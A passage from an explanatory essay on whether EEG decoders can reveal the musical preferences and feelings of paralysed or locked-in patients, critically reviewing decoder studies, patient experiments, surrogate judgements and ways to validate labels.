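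A high reliability can mislead too. Frontal asymmetry, the late positive potential and the reward positivity might each keep people in much the same order from one week to the next, because someone with large brain waves tends to have large brain waves again. Choosing between two tracks requires the *difference* between a person's responses to be stable. If responses to both tracks have reliability r and equal spread, and correlate with each other at r_AB, the reliability of the difference is

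$$r_{\text{diff}} = \frac{r - r_{AB}}{1 - r_{AB}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the response to each track has a reliability of 0.8 and that responses to rock and piano have a correlation of 0.7 across people. The difference between the two responses then has a reliability of only 0.33. The responses could still be useful in a questionnaire about the stability of someone's temperament, but a music player could not rely on them to choose between rock and piano.

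Lu and colleagues' results fit this pattern. In a two-way test of recognising participants across sessions, the best models were about 75% accurate, far more often right than when recognising a pleasant feeling in DEAP. EEG seems to identify people more reliably than it reveals how they feel about a video.

### Fewer electrodes

A cheap headband would do if one electrode were enough, and studies with a single electrode report some of the highest accuracies in the field. *An innovative EEG-based emotion recognition using a single channel-specific feature* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports 83% to 92% on DEAP and on MAHNOB, another dataset in which film viewers rated their own emotions, and 78% on SEED.

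The method turns each channel into a sequence of dominant rhythms and counts three-rhythm "words" in it, such as theta–theta–alpha. Five rhythms give 125 possible words per channel, or 4,000 features across 32 channels. The researchers tested every feature by holding out one trial at a time, then kept the most accurate one. They therefore used the test results to choose the feature, an error that Khan and colleagues found in many papers on DEAP.

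That choice could account for most of the reported accuracy on DEAP and MAHNOB. If none of the 4,000 features carried any information and their predictions were independent, the best would typically get about 31 of DEAP's 40 trials right (78%) and 17 or 18 of MAHNOB's 20 (85% to 90%). Choosing among four classifiers as well would raise these figures slightly, but real features overlap, which would lower them. Luck explains less of the SEED result, because the best of its 7,750 features would reach only about 60% by chance. However, when one SEED trial was held out, the training data still included the same participant's recordings for that clip from the other two sessions.

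The best feature also differed from person to person. To find the right electrode for the man, someone would first have to record him with a full cap and know what he felt. *A Resource-Efficient Multi-Entropy Fusion Method* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) also used one channel and reports 82% for valence on DEAP, about 30 points above the best general-purpose models on the same dataset, which had all 32 channels. The most likely reason for so much better a result from less data is a more lenient test.

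Results are worse when channels are removed from a decoder that has already been trained. Lu and colleagues blanked out random channels, and most models fell close to chance once 60% to 80% were missing. A 14-channel headset lacks 77% of SEED's 62 channels, and a four-channel headband lacks 94%. The test is harsher than real use in one respect, because the missing channels changed from sample to sample. A real headset always lacks the same channels, so a developer can train the decoder for that layout.

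Chen and colleagues removed channels more carefully, keeping those over the areas that matter most for each task. Models that accept any electrode layout generally did better than models that expect a fixed one. Developers know to keep the electrodes over the motor cortex for imagined movement, but the evidence on where to place them for enjoyment is much weaker. A designer with four electrodes therefore can't be confident of putting them in the right places.

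Cheap headsets often differ in the type of electrode as well as the number. Many use dry electrodes, which need no gel and are quick to put on but usually make poorer contact with the skin, so small movements and mains interference show up more in the signal. If the person is lying in bed, a pillow can also press on the electrodes at the back of the head. A decoder trained on people sitting upright with gel electrodes would have to handle both changes. Researchers can measure the loss of accuracy by recording the same volunteers with both devices, in random order, then training a decoder on each device's data and testing it on the other's.

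### From volunteers to patients

The volunteers in these datasets are mostly young and healthy. Their average age is 23 in SEED, 26 in MAHNOB and 27 in DEAP, whereas ALS usually begins after 50. Bouyam and colleagues hope their method will help people with disorders of consciousness, but acknowledge that they have not tested it on patients, whose brain activity may differ.

Brain injury can change the features that decoders use. Severe damage often slows the brain's rhythms. If a patient's main rhythm slows from 10 to 7 cycles a second, it moves from the alpha band into theta, and a decoder with fixed bands will treat it as a different signal. If a surgeon has removed part of the skull to relieve pressure, the EEG is stronger near the opening. If damage halves alpha power at the left frontal electrode, the asymmetry score rises by ln 2, or 0.69, whatever the patient is hearing.

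A constant shift of this kind cancels out when a system compares two tracks for the same patient, but other changes don't. If the injury destroyed an area that responds to pleasant music in volunteers, the expected difference between tracks may be missing or appear elsewhere on the scalp. Alignment methods can make a patient's recordings statistically similar to those of volunteers, but they can't show that a given pattern goes with the same feeling in both.

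How well a decoder trained on volunteers works for a paralysed person depends on the cause of the paralysis. A stroke in the brainstem can leave the cortex largely intact, so the decoder may carry over better to someone with locked-in syndrome from such a stroke than to someone with widespread brain damage.

Training the decoder on recordings the man made early in his ALS would avoid the differences between people, but the decoder would have to work months or years later, after the disease had further changed his brain and body. The early recordings would include activity from facial muscles he later lost the use of. Repeating the calibration as the disease progressed, and testing each earlier decoder on the newest recordings, would at least show, while he could still correct the decoder, how quickly it was going out of date.

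## What has been decoded from patients who cannot communicate?

Very little research has tried to decode emotion from patients who cannot communicate. Galiotta and colleagues reviewed 27 studies that tested EEG interfaces on people with disorders of consciousness, about 390 patients in all. Only one study used brain rhythms evoked by emotional material as its control signal. Most of the others tested active interfaces, which require the patient to follow instructions. Counting laughing faces on request, for example, is evidence of awareness but not of how the patient feels about laughter.

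### Laughing and crying clips

Pan and colleagues tested both abilities in the same patients. They recorded 30 channels of EEG from eight people with severe brain injuries and eight healthy volunteers. According to the paper's abstract, five of the patients were vegetative and three were minimally conscious, but its table of individual patients lists three as vegetative and five as minimally conscious.

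Each trial began with an instruction to count either the happy clips or the sad ones. Two 1.4-second clips, one of someone laughing and one of someone crying, then appeared eight times each. Every patient did 20 trials to calibrate the decoders and 50 to test them. The researchers ran the test trials over five days, ten a day, because the patients tired easily.

One decoder, for attention, used the P300, the positive wave that targets produce, to pick the clip the patient seemed to be counting. The other, for emotion, used band power and differential entropy from 18 seconds of EEG per clip to choose between happy and sad. Chance was 50% on both tests, and the researchers counted scores of 64% (32 of 50 trials) or higher as significant.

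| Patient | Diagnosis | Attention to the instructed clip | Emotion features | Coma recovery score, before and one month after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vegetative | 52% | 52% | 7, 7 |
| 2 | Minimally conscious | 78% | 68% | 9, 11 |
| 3 | Vegetative | 68% | 66% | 5, 13 |
| 4 | Minimally conscious | 54% | 50% | 10, 10 |
| 5 | Minimally conscious | 56% | 48% | 9, 9 |
| 6 | Minimally conscious | 66% | 60% | 8, 8 |
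| 7 | Vegetative | 50% | 54% | 7, 7 |
| 8 | Minimally conscious | 58% | 58% | 8, 8 |
| Healthy volunteers | | 78–100% | 68–90% | |

Three patients passed on attention, and two of them also passed on emotion. If all eight patients had been guessing, two or more would have reached 64% on emotion only about 3% of the time, so luck probably doesn't explain both results. The evidence for either patient alone is weaker. With a strict correction for testing eight people, neither emotion score would be significant, although patient 2's attention score still would. Even at 68% accuracy, 16 of 50 trials would be labeled wrong.

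The healthy volunteers' results also suggest that emotion was harder to decode than attention. The volunteers averaged 95% for attention and 79% for emotion. The paper's text reports scores of at least 78% on both tests, but its table shows emotion scores as low as 68%.

The labels were based on the clips themselves, and nobody knew how the patients felt about them. Healthy volunteers rated the laughing clips as much more pleasant than the crying ones (7.1 against 2.4), but a patient might find a stranger's laughter irritating or feel nothing at all. Pan and colleagues leave open whether the clips made anyone happy or sad. They also used no neutral clips, so they could not tell whether a patient was responding to the laughter, the crying or both.

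The scoring makes the emotion result harder to interpret. Each trial contained both a happy and a sad clip, but the emotion decoder labelled the whole trial as one or the other, and the researchers appear to have counted the label as correct if it matched the clip they had told the patient to watch. If so, a patient who reacted strongly to both clips but ignored the instruction would score about 50%. That would explain why no patient passed on emotion without also passing on attention, and it would make the test a poor guide to what a passive system could detect.

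Muscle activity may also have contributed. Beta and gamma activity at the sides and back of the head was stronger for laughing clips in the two successful patients and in two of the volunteers. These patients were not completely paralysed, so the laughter may have made them smile faintly. The researchers do not describe recording the facial muscles, which could have shown whether it did.

A month later, patients 2 and 3 had improved on the coma recovery scale and the other six had not. Patient 3, diagnosed as vegetative at the time of the experiment, had become minimally conscious. This somewhat supports the idea that the EEG detected awareness, or the beginnings of recovery, that the bedside examination had missed, but it doesn't show that the decoder identified the patient's feelings correctly.

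### Later work on emotion

Only one study in the review relied on emotional rhythms, and it came from an overlapping group of researchers. In *An EEG-Based Brain Computer Interface for Emotion Recognition*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2021) showed positive and negative video clips one at a time and gave feedback after each. The patients had nothing to count, so this setup is much closer to what a music player would do. Ten healthy volunteers averaged 91.5% accuracy, and three of eight patients scored significantly above chance.

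Galiotta and colleagues report that two of those three patients were minimally conscious and the third had emerged from that state, so none was vegetative. Patients who have emerged can, by definition, communicate or use objects for their purpose. The third patient might therefore have been able to say whether a clip was pleasant, but the labels again described the clips.

*Theta-band EEG functional connectivity during emotional music in disorders of consciousness* (2026) describes a larger and more recent experiment, which recorded 48 patients at rest and while they listened to sad, fearful, happy and peaceful music. It measured how closely theta rhythms were synchronized across different parts of the scalp, and found differences between vegetative and minimally conscious patients. Some of those differences were also present at rest. The measure may therefore help with diagnosis, but a difference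 between diagnoses can't show which of the four kinds of music a given patient was enjoying, and a music player would need that information.

There is even less evidence on emotion in completely locked-in patients. *Emotional Processing and Experience in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, a review, describes an experiment in which Kotchoubey and colleagues played joyful and sad exclamations to two such patients, one of whom had ALS. In both patients, event-related potentials differed between the joyful and sad sounds. According to the review, this shows that their brains told the sounds apart, but not whether the patients recognised the emotions or felt anything themselves.

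The same review adds to the doubts about using decoders trained on healthy people. In brain-scanning studies, people with ALS had less activity in the right hemisphere and limbic system than healthy people did when responding to emotional material, and more activity in parts of the left hemisphere.

Much of the work meant to help locked-in people has not involved them. Proverbio and Cesati tested only healthy volunteers, as did Bouyam and colleagues. In *ERP Signatures of Stimulus Choice in Fixed-Gaze BCI Communication*, Proverbio and Dishi (2025) recorded EEG from 25 healthy students as they looked at drawings of needs such as hunger, pain and a wish for music. The students imagined pressing a button whenever a drawing showed the need the researchers had assigned. The P300 was larger for assigned needs than for the others.

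This is a sensible way to develop a method before trying it with someone who tires quickly. But the students practised with real button presses first, which a paralysed person can't do. They could also look at the screen for 40 minutes, whereas people in the completely locked-in state often can't keep their eyes open or focused. The experiment shows that EEG can reveal which drawing a person is watching for, but it doesn't test whether EEG can reveal what they want, because the researchers chose the need each time.

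### Answers from completely locked-in people

Research on deliberate answering has involved more patients, but it includes a retracted paper. *Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State*, published by Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues in January 2017, reported that four people with ALS had answered yes-or-no questions with more than 70% accuracy. Two were permanently in the completely locked-in state and two were entering it. The patients thought "yes" or "no" in response to statements such as "Berlin is the capital of France", while a device shone near-infrared light into their heads to measure blood oxygen. Answers decoded from EEG in the same sessions were no more accurate than chance.

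In 2019 Martin Spüler, a computer scientist at the University of Tübingen, where the lead researchers also worked, published a reanalysis that found no evidence of communication. The German Research Foundation, which had helped fund the work, then found that Ujwal Chaudhary and the senior researcher, Niels Birbaumer, had committed scientific misconduct. The journal *PLOS Biology* retracted the paper that December. Both men stood by their findings, but the 70% figure can't be used as evidence that the patients communicated. The paper's negative result for EEG shouldn't carry much weight either, since it comes from the same data.

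In the retracted paper, Chaudhary and colleagues also suggested why earlier interfaces had failed. People who lose all movement might gradually lose goal-directed thought as well, because nothing they intend ever has an effect. If so, passive decoding might be the only option for the man with the two tracks. The researchers acknowledged that a single completely locked-in person who learned to control an interface would refute the idea.

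The man who asked for the band Tool seems to be that person, since he selected letters by deliberately changing the pitch of a tone in the 2022 study by Chaudhary and colleagues. Chaudhary and Birbaumer led this work too, so it would be good for another group to repeat it. Still, intelligible sentences are harder to explain away than a percentage of correct answers, because a decoder picking up noise might answer several yes-or-no questions correctly by chance but would hardly ever spell the name of a band.

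Some people who seem to have reached this stage can still move their eyes slightly, but too little for ordinary eye trackers to use. Tonin, Jaramillo-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Auditory Electrooculogram-based Communication System for ALS Patients*, recorded these movements with electrodes near the eyes. Four patients on the verge of the completely locked-in state used the system to form complete sentences. It makes sense to check for remaining eye movement before trying to decode anything from the brain.

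An unrelated group in Texas has since obtained answers using EEG. *EEG-Based Auditory BCI for Communication in a Completely Locked-In Patient* (Liu, Racz and colleagues, 2025) describes a 58-year-old man with ALS who had used an eye tracker until 2020 and then small movements of his eyebrows, eyes and cheeks. By March 2024 he had no muscle control, although no clinician had formally diagnosed the completely locked-in state.

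In three training sessions, he learned to strengthen his alpha and beta rhythms when told to "make it noisy" and to let them return to baseline when told to "make it clean". In the next four sessions, noisy meant yes and clean meant no. After each question, a tone indicated the decoder's provisional answer and grew louder as the decoder became more confident.

The researchers asked him two kinds of question. On general knowledge, such as whether a year has 1,000 days, he did no better than chance in two of the four sessions. In the other two, his Cohen's kappa was a little above 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A kappa of 0.2 corresponds to 60% accuracy when yes and no are equally common.

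He seemed to do far better on questions about his own needs. There were only 13 of these, and Liu and colleagues report that 12 were correct (80%, 100% and 100% over three sessions). In the last session, his answers to successive questions indicated that he was uncomfortable, his back hurt, and he would like a lower back massage.

The weak point is how the researchers decided which answers were correct. After each response, his carer rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as correct. A carer who has just heard that a bedridden man's back hurts is likely to find this believable, whether or not he meant to say it. The percentages also describe what he would have scored with a decision threshold that the researchers fixed for the analysis, because they thought some of the thresholds used during the sessions were too strict.

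Liu and colleagues suggest that he tried harder when the questions mattered to him. That is plausible, and it would be encouraging for a system that asks about music. But lenient scoring could explain equally well why his answers about his needs were supposedly perfect while his general-knowledge answers in the same session were at chance. The test would be much stronger if a carer wrote down the expected answer before hearing the system's.

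Liu and colleagues describe the implanted speller as the only earlier published case of communication through a brain–computer interface in this state, but other accounts differ. Adama and Bogdan (2025), in *Assessing consciousness in patients with locked-in syndrome using their EEG*, mention an EEG study in which completely locked-in patients reached accuracies of up to 90% by attending to vibrations on the skin or imagining movements. *Electroencephalography-based endogenous brain–computer interface for online communication with a completely locked-in patient* (2019) also used EEG. Only a handful of such people are on record, so it is hard to say what proportion of completely locked-in patients could learn to answer.

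### Imagined movement in 42 patients

Trials with brain-injured patients have been larger. *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness* (2026) recruited 42 patients and two able-bodied volunteers, and recorded them with a wireless 16-channel headset in hospitals, care homes and private homes. Patients imagined two movements, such as lifting a weight with the right arm or moving the feet. Those who passed an initial assessment went on to training, where they heard a sound move left or right according to the decoder's output. In the last phase, they answered yes-or-no questions, recorded by a relative or carer, by imagining one movement or the other.

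| Diagnosis | Patients | Passed the assessment | Reached the questions | Question runs significantly above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetative | 14 | 8 | 6 | 26 of 57 (46%) |
| Minimally conscious | 17 | 13 | 12 | 51 of 112 (46%) |
| Locked-in, one of them completely | 11 | 10 | 10 | 88 of 124 (71%) |

Overall, 31 of the 42 patients (74%) passed the assessment, including more than half of the vegetative patients. The analysis was lenient, so passing may not mean that a patient could follow instructions. For each run of trials, the software tried 84 combinations of electrodes, frequency bands and other settings, and kept the one with the highest accuracy. It also compared the best moment in the 6.6 seconds after the instruction with the best moment in the second before it. The longer period gave noise more chances to produce a high peak.

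Decoding accuracy for questions averaged 76% to 78% in the vegetative and minimally conscious groups and over 80% in the locked-in group. But the same method scored 54% to 65.5% on the baseline period, when a decoder should be right about half the time. The researchers also ran the analysis on shuffled labels, which is a fairer comparison, but they used the baseline to decide which runs were significant.

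Another problem with the assessment is that it presented each imagined movement in blocks of 15, as in the design at the centre of the dispute between Cruse and Goldfine. Slow drift can inflate accuracy in such a design, and the researchers left the assessment runs out of one of their comparisons for that reason. The question runs mixed yes and no at random, so those results are more trustworthy.

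Even there, the researchers decoded the answers afterwards, from runs of 48 questions whose correct answers they knew. They say nobody has yet tested whether these patients can reliably answer a single new question. Repeating each question and averaging the responses might work, but it would be slow, and a patient asked twenty times whether he would like the piano piece may well change his mind.

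### How many patients have hidden awareness?

Estimates of how many patients can follow commands only in their brain activity depend heavily on the test. The best-known figure is 25%, from the 241 visibly unresponsive patients described earlier. Galiotta and colleagues report a study by Pan's group in which 44% of 78 patients scored above chance. That sample included 33 minimally conscious people, who are more likely to be able to follow a command, and patients needed to pass only one of three tests. With a 5% false-positive rate on each test, about 14% of patients would pass at least one by guessing. Still, those who passed tended to have recovered more three months later, which would be surprising if most had passed by guessing.

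Passing such a test does not mean that a patient can hold a conversation. Only seven of the 27 studies in the review tried to support communication, and they asked very few questions. Two vegetative patients who had done well at noticing vibrations used the same system to answer questions. One got four out of five right, and the other got six and then seven out of ten. Someone guessing would get at least four out of five right 19% of the time, and at least seven out of ten 17% of the time. A minimally conscious patient who had scored 70% in the assessment correctly answered only one of six questions about his own life.

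These numbers are too small to show whether the patients could answer. With the music player, a carer therefore shouldn't treat a patient's "yes" to the rock track as a choice just because the patient once passed a test of awareness.

### Fluctuating wakefulness

Many patients drift between alertness, drowsiness and sleep in the course of a session, and paralysis can hide it. If a patient is alert for a share w of the questions and answers them with accuracy a, and the rest of the answers are random, then

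$$\text{overall accuracy} = w\,a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - w)$$

A patient who is 90% accurate when alert, but is alert only half the time, will score 70%. A patient who is alert for only a fifth of the questions will score 58% and fail Pan and colleagues' 64% threshold, despite being able to answer well when alert. This is one reason a failed test is poor evidence that a patient is unaware.

Data from the imagined-movement study are consistent with this. Among locked-in patients, 73% of the variation in accuracy was between patients, so some were consistently good and others consistently poor. Among minimally conscious patients, only 10% was between patients, and most of the rest was between runs in the same patient. Changing alertness would produce this pattern, but so would noise. The researchers alternated morning and afternoon sessions, and between runs they allowed a gentle massage to rouse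 patients who seemed to have fallen asleep.

Drowsiness can also bias the results. In Liu and colleagues' system, the patient answered "no" by leaving his brain rhythms at baseline, so he could appear to be answering no when he had stopped paying attention. The researchers ended some runs early when he yawned or seemed to lose interest. The system could also time out without an answer if the evidence stayed weak for 20 seconds.

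An emotion decoder might confuse drowsiness with sadness. In the two patients whose emotion scores passed in Pan and colleagues' experiment, watching crying clips was associated with more delta activity at the front of the head and more theta further back, while watching laughing clips was associated with more beta and gamma. Delta and theta also strengthen as people become drowsy. A decoder that had learned this pattern could record the piano piece as disliked if it made the man sleepy. Like the yes-or-no system, the decoder would need a way to give no label.

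Testing patients repeatedly makes it more likely that researchers will test them when they are able to respond, but it also raises the risk of a false positive. In one study in Galiotta and colleagues' review, 10 of 20 patients scored above chance in the first session, and all 20 did so in their best run. With a 5% false-positive rate per run, a patient who only guessed would have a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten runs.

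To avoid this, researchers can judge how alert a patient is before they look at the answers. Adama and Bogdan designed a score from 0 to 1 that combines the strength of several EEG rhythms, the complexity of the signal and the connections between channels. They hope it will show when to start a conversation. They tried it on four people with ALS who could still answer with slight eye movements, and compared the score with how well each person answered. As they point out, there is no independent way to know whether someone who can't move at all is conscious at a given moment, so the score could be wrong without anyone noticing.

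## How can a decoder be checked when the person cannot confirm its output?

The paralysed man is the only person who knows how he felt about the rock track. Without his report, researchers can't calibrate a decoder on him in the normal way or tell whether its output is right. They need a substitute, such as the type of music they played, the reports of healthy volunteers, a relative's opinion, things he said before he lost his speech, or any small choice he can still make. With some of these substitutes, a decoder can get an excellent test score even if it is wrong about almost everything he feels.

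### Why more recordings don't settle it

Suppose an EEG feature is 9 units while the man hears rock and 3 while he hears piano. If the feature follows the formula x = 5 + 2v, where v is how much he likes a track, then he likes rock (v = 2) and mildly dislikes piano (v = −1). If it follows x = 5 − 2v, he dislikes rock (v = −2) and mildly likes piano (v = 1). Both formulas fit the recording exactly, and both would still fit after a thousand tracks.

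Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this for systems that watch what people do and infer what they want. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour π. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, so every pair that satisfies

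$$p(R) = \pi$$

fits the evidence. Any reward function at all belongs to some such pair, because one possible planner produces the behaviour π whatever the person wants. The true pair also has a mirror image. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R), then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Someone who wanted the opposite of everything the real person wants, and always acted against their own wishes, would behave exactly like the real person. The proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't tell the two apart.

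Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. By that measure, the mirror image is about as simple as the truth, since reversing two signs takes very little code. An explanation in which the person wants nothing and just follows fixed rules is among the simplest, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a full proof, that the true explanation is more complicated.

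Their theorem is about behaviour, but the same algebra works for EEG. The planner is replaced by a response pattern g that turns the man's liking v into a signal x = g(v). Reversing both the pattern and the liking gives the same signal. A system that got the sign wrong would do worse than one that chose at random, because it would keep playing whatever he liked least.

People can judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. A modest assumption of this kind might be enough to fix the sign for the man. Hardly anyone enjoys having a tube pushed into their airway to clear it, so if the feature falls whenever a nurse does this, low values probably mean displeasure. But this also assumes that the feature responds the same way to a tube and to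 dull music. All the usual substitutes for a person's own labels rely on assumptions like these, either about what the person likes or about how their brain responds.

### Labels from the music or from volunteers

Pan and colleagues labelled laughing clips happy and crying clips sad, and most emotion experiments with patients do something similar. These labels describe the average person's taste. If the man finds cheerful pop irritating and loves loud, gloomy rock, his calibration labels will be backwards. Researchers could play him 50 tracks of each kind, fit a decoder on some, test it on the rest and measure 90% accuracy, even though the decoder was wrong about his feelings on 90% of the test tracks. Cross-validation can't detect this because the test labels contain the same mistake as the training labels.

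Testing a decoder on events that nearly everyone likes or dislikes reduces the risk of misjudging how the person feels, but these events tend to differ in many other ways too. A painful procedure makes people tense their muscles, which also affects the EEG signal, so a decoder that separates the procedure from rest may have learned little about pleasure.

Training the decoder on volunteers' own ratings avoids assumptions about the man's taste but assumes that his brain responds as theirs do. That assumption is weak even among healthy people, since decoders for viewers' own ratings have done little better than chance on people they were not trained on. The decoder will also produce labels for him whether or not it works.

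### What relatives know

Even a relative who has lived with the man for thirty years, and who seems a much better source than a stranger's EEG, can be wrong about what he would want. Relatives already make medical decisions for people who can't make their own. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 studies that asked patients what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and asked their representatives to predict the answers. The representatives were right 68% of the time across 19,526 pairs of answers. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

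The skill that 68% represents depends on how often patients agreed with each other. If 68% of them would refuse a treatment, someone who always predicted refusal would also be right 68% of the time. The questions were also about end-of-life care, which families may rarely talk about. The man's wife has probably heard him complain about the piano and might predict his musical choices more accurately.

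Her opinions are still an awkward standard for testing a decoder. If the decoder is right in a share a of cases, she is right in a share q, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree in a share

$$m = aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

With q at 0.68, a perfect decoder would agree with her only 68% of the time. A decoder that agreed with her 85% of the time would be suspicious. She is wrong about 32 of every 100 pairs of tracks, and the decoder would disagree with her about only 15, so it would have to repeat at least 17 of her mistakes. This could easily happen if developers had trained it on her opinions.

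Relatives can misjudge how locked-in people rate their own lives. In *Quality of life and mental health in the locked-in-state* (Aust, Linse and colleagues, 2022), 15 people with ALS used an eye tracker to rate their lives from 0 to 100 without help from their partners, who separately estimated the patients' ratings. On average, the two sets of ratings did not differ significantly, but individual partners made large errors. Eight partners guessed too low and six too high. The patients whose partners guessed too low gave a median rating of 78, compared with 45 for those whose partners guessed too high.

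Partners therefore seem to guess too close to the middle, as anyone with incomplete information would. Labels based on their guesses would be least accurate for people who are doing unusually well or badly. Partners also tended to underestimate patients' satisfaction with family, one of the most important areas of life. Of the 13 who estimated it, seven guessed too low, by an average of 26 points, and one guessed too high.

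Carers show this pessimism in other studies too. *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life* (Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues, 2019) found that carers overestimated depression in locked-in people with ALS. In *Quality of Life Assessments in Individuals With Young-Onset Dementia and Their Caregivers*, patients rated their own quality of life at 35.7 on average, while their carers rated it at 29.0, a gap of about one standard deviation.

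Carers may also be unaware of a feeling. *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome* reports that 49% of 51 participants had pain and that most of those in pain had not told clinical staff. All 51 could communicate well enough to complete a survey.

### How locked-in people rate their lives

People in the locked-in state often find life more worthwhile than many healthy people imagine. In *A European survey on attitudes towards pain and end of life issues*, 56% of 3,332 conference attendees, about half of them clinicians, said they would not want to be kept alive in that state. Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, asked members of a French patients' association to rate their lives from −5 (as bad as the worst period they had ever known) to +5 (as good as the best period before they became locked in). Of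 the 65 people analyzed, 47 (72%) gave a rating of zero or above, which the researchers counted as happy. The median rating was +3 in this group and −4 in the unhappy group.

The 72% is an uncertain estimate of the share of locked-in people who are happy. The researchers invited 168 people, but 77 did not reply and 26 left out essential answers. Depending on how those 103 people felt, between 28% and 89% of those invited were happy. Helpers passed on the answers, so some patients may have said what they thought a carer wanted to hear. Bruno and colleagues expected most of these biases to make the group look happier than it was. More than half the participants had also regained some speech, so they were less cut off than the man with the two tracks.

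Happy people did not always want treatment to prolong their lives. Only about half of the happy group wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, and 58% of people overall said they did not. Four of the 59 people who answered a question about euthanasia (7%) wanted it.

The survey is good evidence that a developer shouldn't assume a paralysed person is miserable. If someone set the decoder's zero point on that assumption, the decoder would report low mood whatever the man felt. The mistake wouldn't affect a comparison between two tracks, since it shifts both scores equally, but it would make a daily report on his mood to his doctors inaccurate.

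### Reports from before speech is lost

Ratings the man gave early in his illness are better labels than a relative's opinions because they come from him, but they can become outdated. *Towards clinical application of implantable brain–computer interfaces for people with late-stage ALS* describes response shift, in which people with severe illness change the standards by which they judge their lives. This helps explain why many rate their quality of life highly even when they can hardly move.

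His opinion of his life at diagnosis is therefore a poor guide to his opinion five years later. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a survey that followed 39 locked-in people from 2007 to 2013. Nearly 75% reported a stable or better quality of life in 2013. Their level of disability in 2007 did not predict their 2013 ratings, so an observer who knew only their physical condition could not have identified the people whose lives had got worse.

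Taste in music may be steadier than this, and researchers could measure how steady it is before he loses his speech by asking him every three months to choose one track from each of the same 50 pairs. If he reverses five choices each time, three-month-old labels disagree with his current choices 10% of the time. The measurements stop when he can no longer answer, so they would miss any larger change afterwards.

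### Choices and rewards

People who can still reach, look or press a switch can provide labels through their choices. Systematic preference assessment collects these choices from people with profound disabilities who can't answer questions. Carers suggest items, staff let the person try each one, and the person then chooses between them in pairs. The more often the person chooses an item when it is offered, the higher it ranks.

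The ranking shows which items the person prefers to the alternatives, but a track can come first just because the others were worse. A reinforcer assessment tests whether the chosen item works as a reward. Staff give the person a switch that does nothing and count the presses. They then connect it, so each press plays 15 seconds of the track. If presses rise from four to twenty in ten minutes, fall when staff disconnect the switch, and rise again when they reconnect it, the person is probably pressing to hear the music.

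Lively music might also make someone move more in general. Staff can check this by playing the track just as often regardless of what the person does. If the person presses much more when pressing controls the music, excitement alone can't explain the difference. Researchers can use this procedure to test an EEG decoder without relying on anyone's description of a feeling. If the decoder correctly ranks one track above another, the person should do more to hear the higher-ranked track.

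Some patients with brain injuries might be able to take a simple version of the test. Galiotta and colleagues mention that clinicians test whether patients can follow a command by asking them to look at or reach for one of two objects. Patients who do so show that they understood the request, but those who look at an object without being asked may only be looking at the brighter one. To find out whether patients want an object, staff would have to let their responses affect what happens next.

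A completely locked-in person who can control a brain–computer interface could use a brain signal instead of the switch. The man who spelled his request for Tool could raise or lower a tone this way. Researchers could have a high tone start the rock track in some sessions and the piano in others, then compare how often he produced the high tone in each. They would have to measure the tone before the music started, because the music could change the signal.

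### Checking with yes-or-no answers

An active interface is easier to calibrate because the instruction supplies the label. When Liu and colleagues told their patient to "make it noisy", they knew what they had asked him to do without knowing how he felt. The label is correct whenever he hears the instruction, understands it and tries to follow it. Researchers can then ask him questions with known answers to measure how often the interface gets his reply right. To beat chance at the usual 5% level, he would need to answer at least 15 out of 20 correctly.

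Once he passes, researchers can ask whether he preferred the track he just heard to the one before, and compare his answers with the emotion decoder's output. The formula for agreement with a relative works here too. If the interface is 80% accurate and the decoder agrees with it 62% of the time, the decoder's own accuracy is about (0.62 − 0.20)/0.60, or 70%. This assumes the two make mistakes independently, but drowsiness could affect both. If the interface classifies a drowsy patient's signals as "no" and the decoder classifies them as "disliked", the two will agree even though he has expressed no preference.

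In Liu and colleagues' study, the carer considered the time of day and the patient's behaviour during the session when judging his answers to questions about his needs. This is sensible in everyday care, but it lets the carer's expectations influence the score.

### When the helper supplies the message

Facilitated communication shows how much damage those expectations can do. A facilitator supports the hand, arm or shoulder of a person with a disability while the person points to letters. Supporters said the method revealed unsuspected intelligence in people who had hardly been able to communicate. The typed messages were often fluent, and the facilitators believed they were only steadying an arm.

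A message-passing test can show whether the person or the facilitator is writing. Researchers show the person a picture that the facilitator can't see and ask what it was. In a stricter version, both see a picture, but neither knows what the other has seen. If the person sees a key, the facilitator sees a cup, and the typed word is "cup", the word came from the facilitator. Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues, in *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*, explain that hiding information in this way is the standard test of authorship. They found no new tests published since 2014 and concluded from the earlier ones that facilitators influence the messages.

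*Controlled Studies*, a list on a website critical of the method, describes one of those tests, which Saloviita and colleagues published in 2014. Eleven people worked with familiar staff in familiar surroundings. The typed answers were correct when the facilitators knew the answer, but when the facilitators did not know it or could not see the keyboard, the whole group produced only three answers that were at least partly correct.

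The same list describes a 2003 experiment that helps explain why facilitators are so convinced. Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow asked students to sense a partner's answers to simple questions through tiny muscle movements. The partner worked with the researchers and had heard none of the questions. The students still answered easy questions correctly more often than chance, and they believed much of the influence on their answers had come from the partner.

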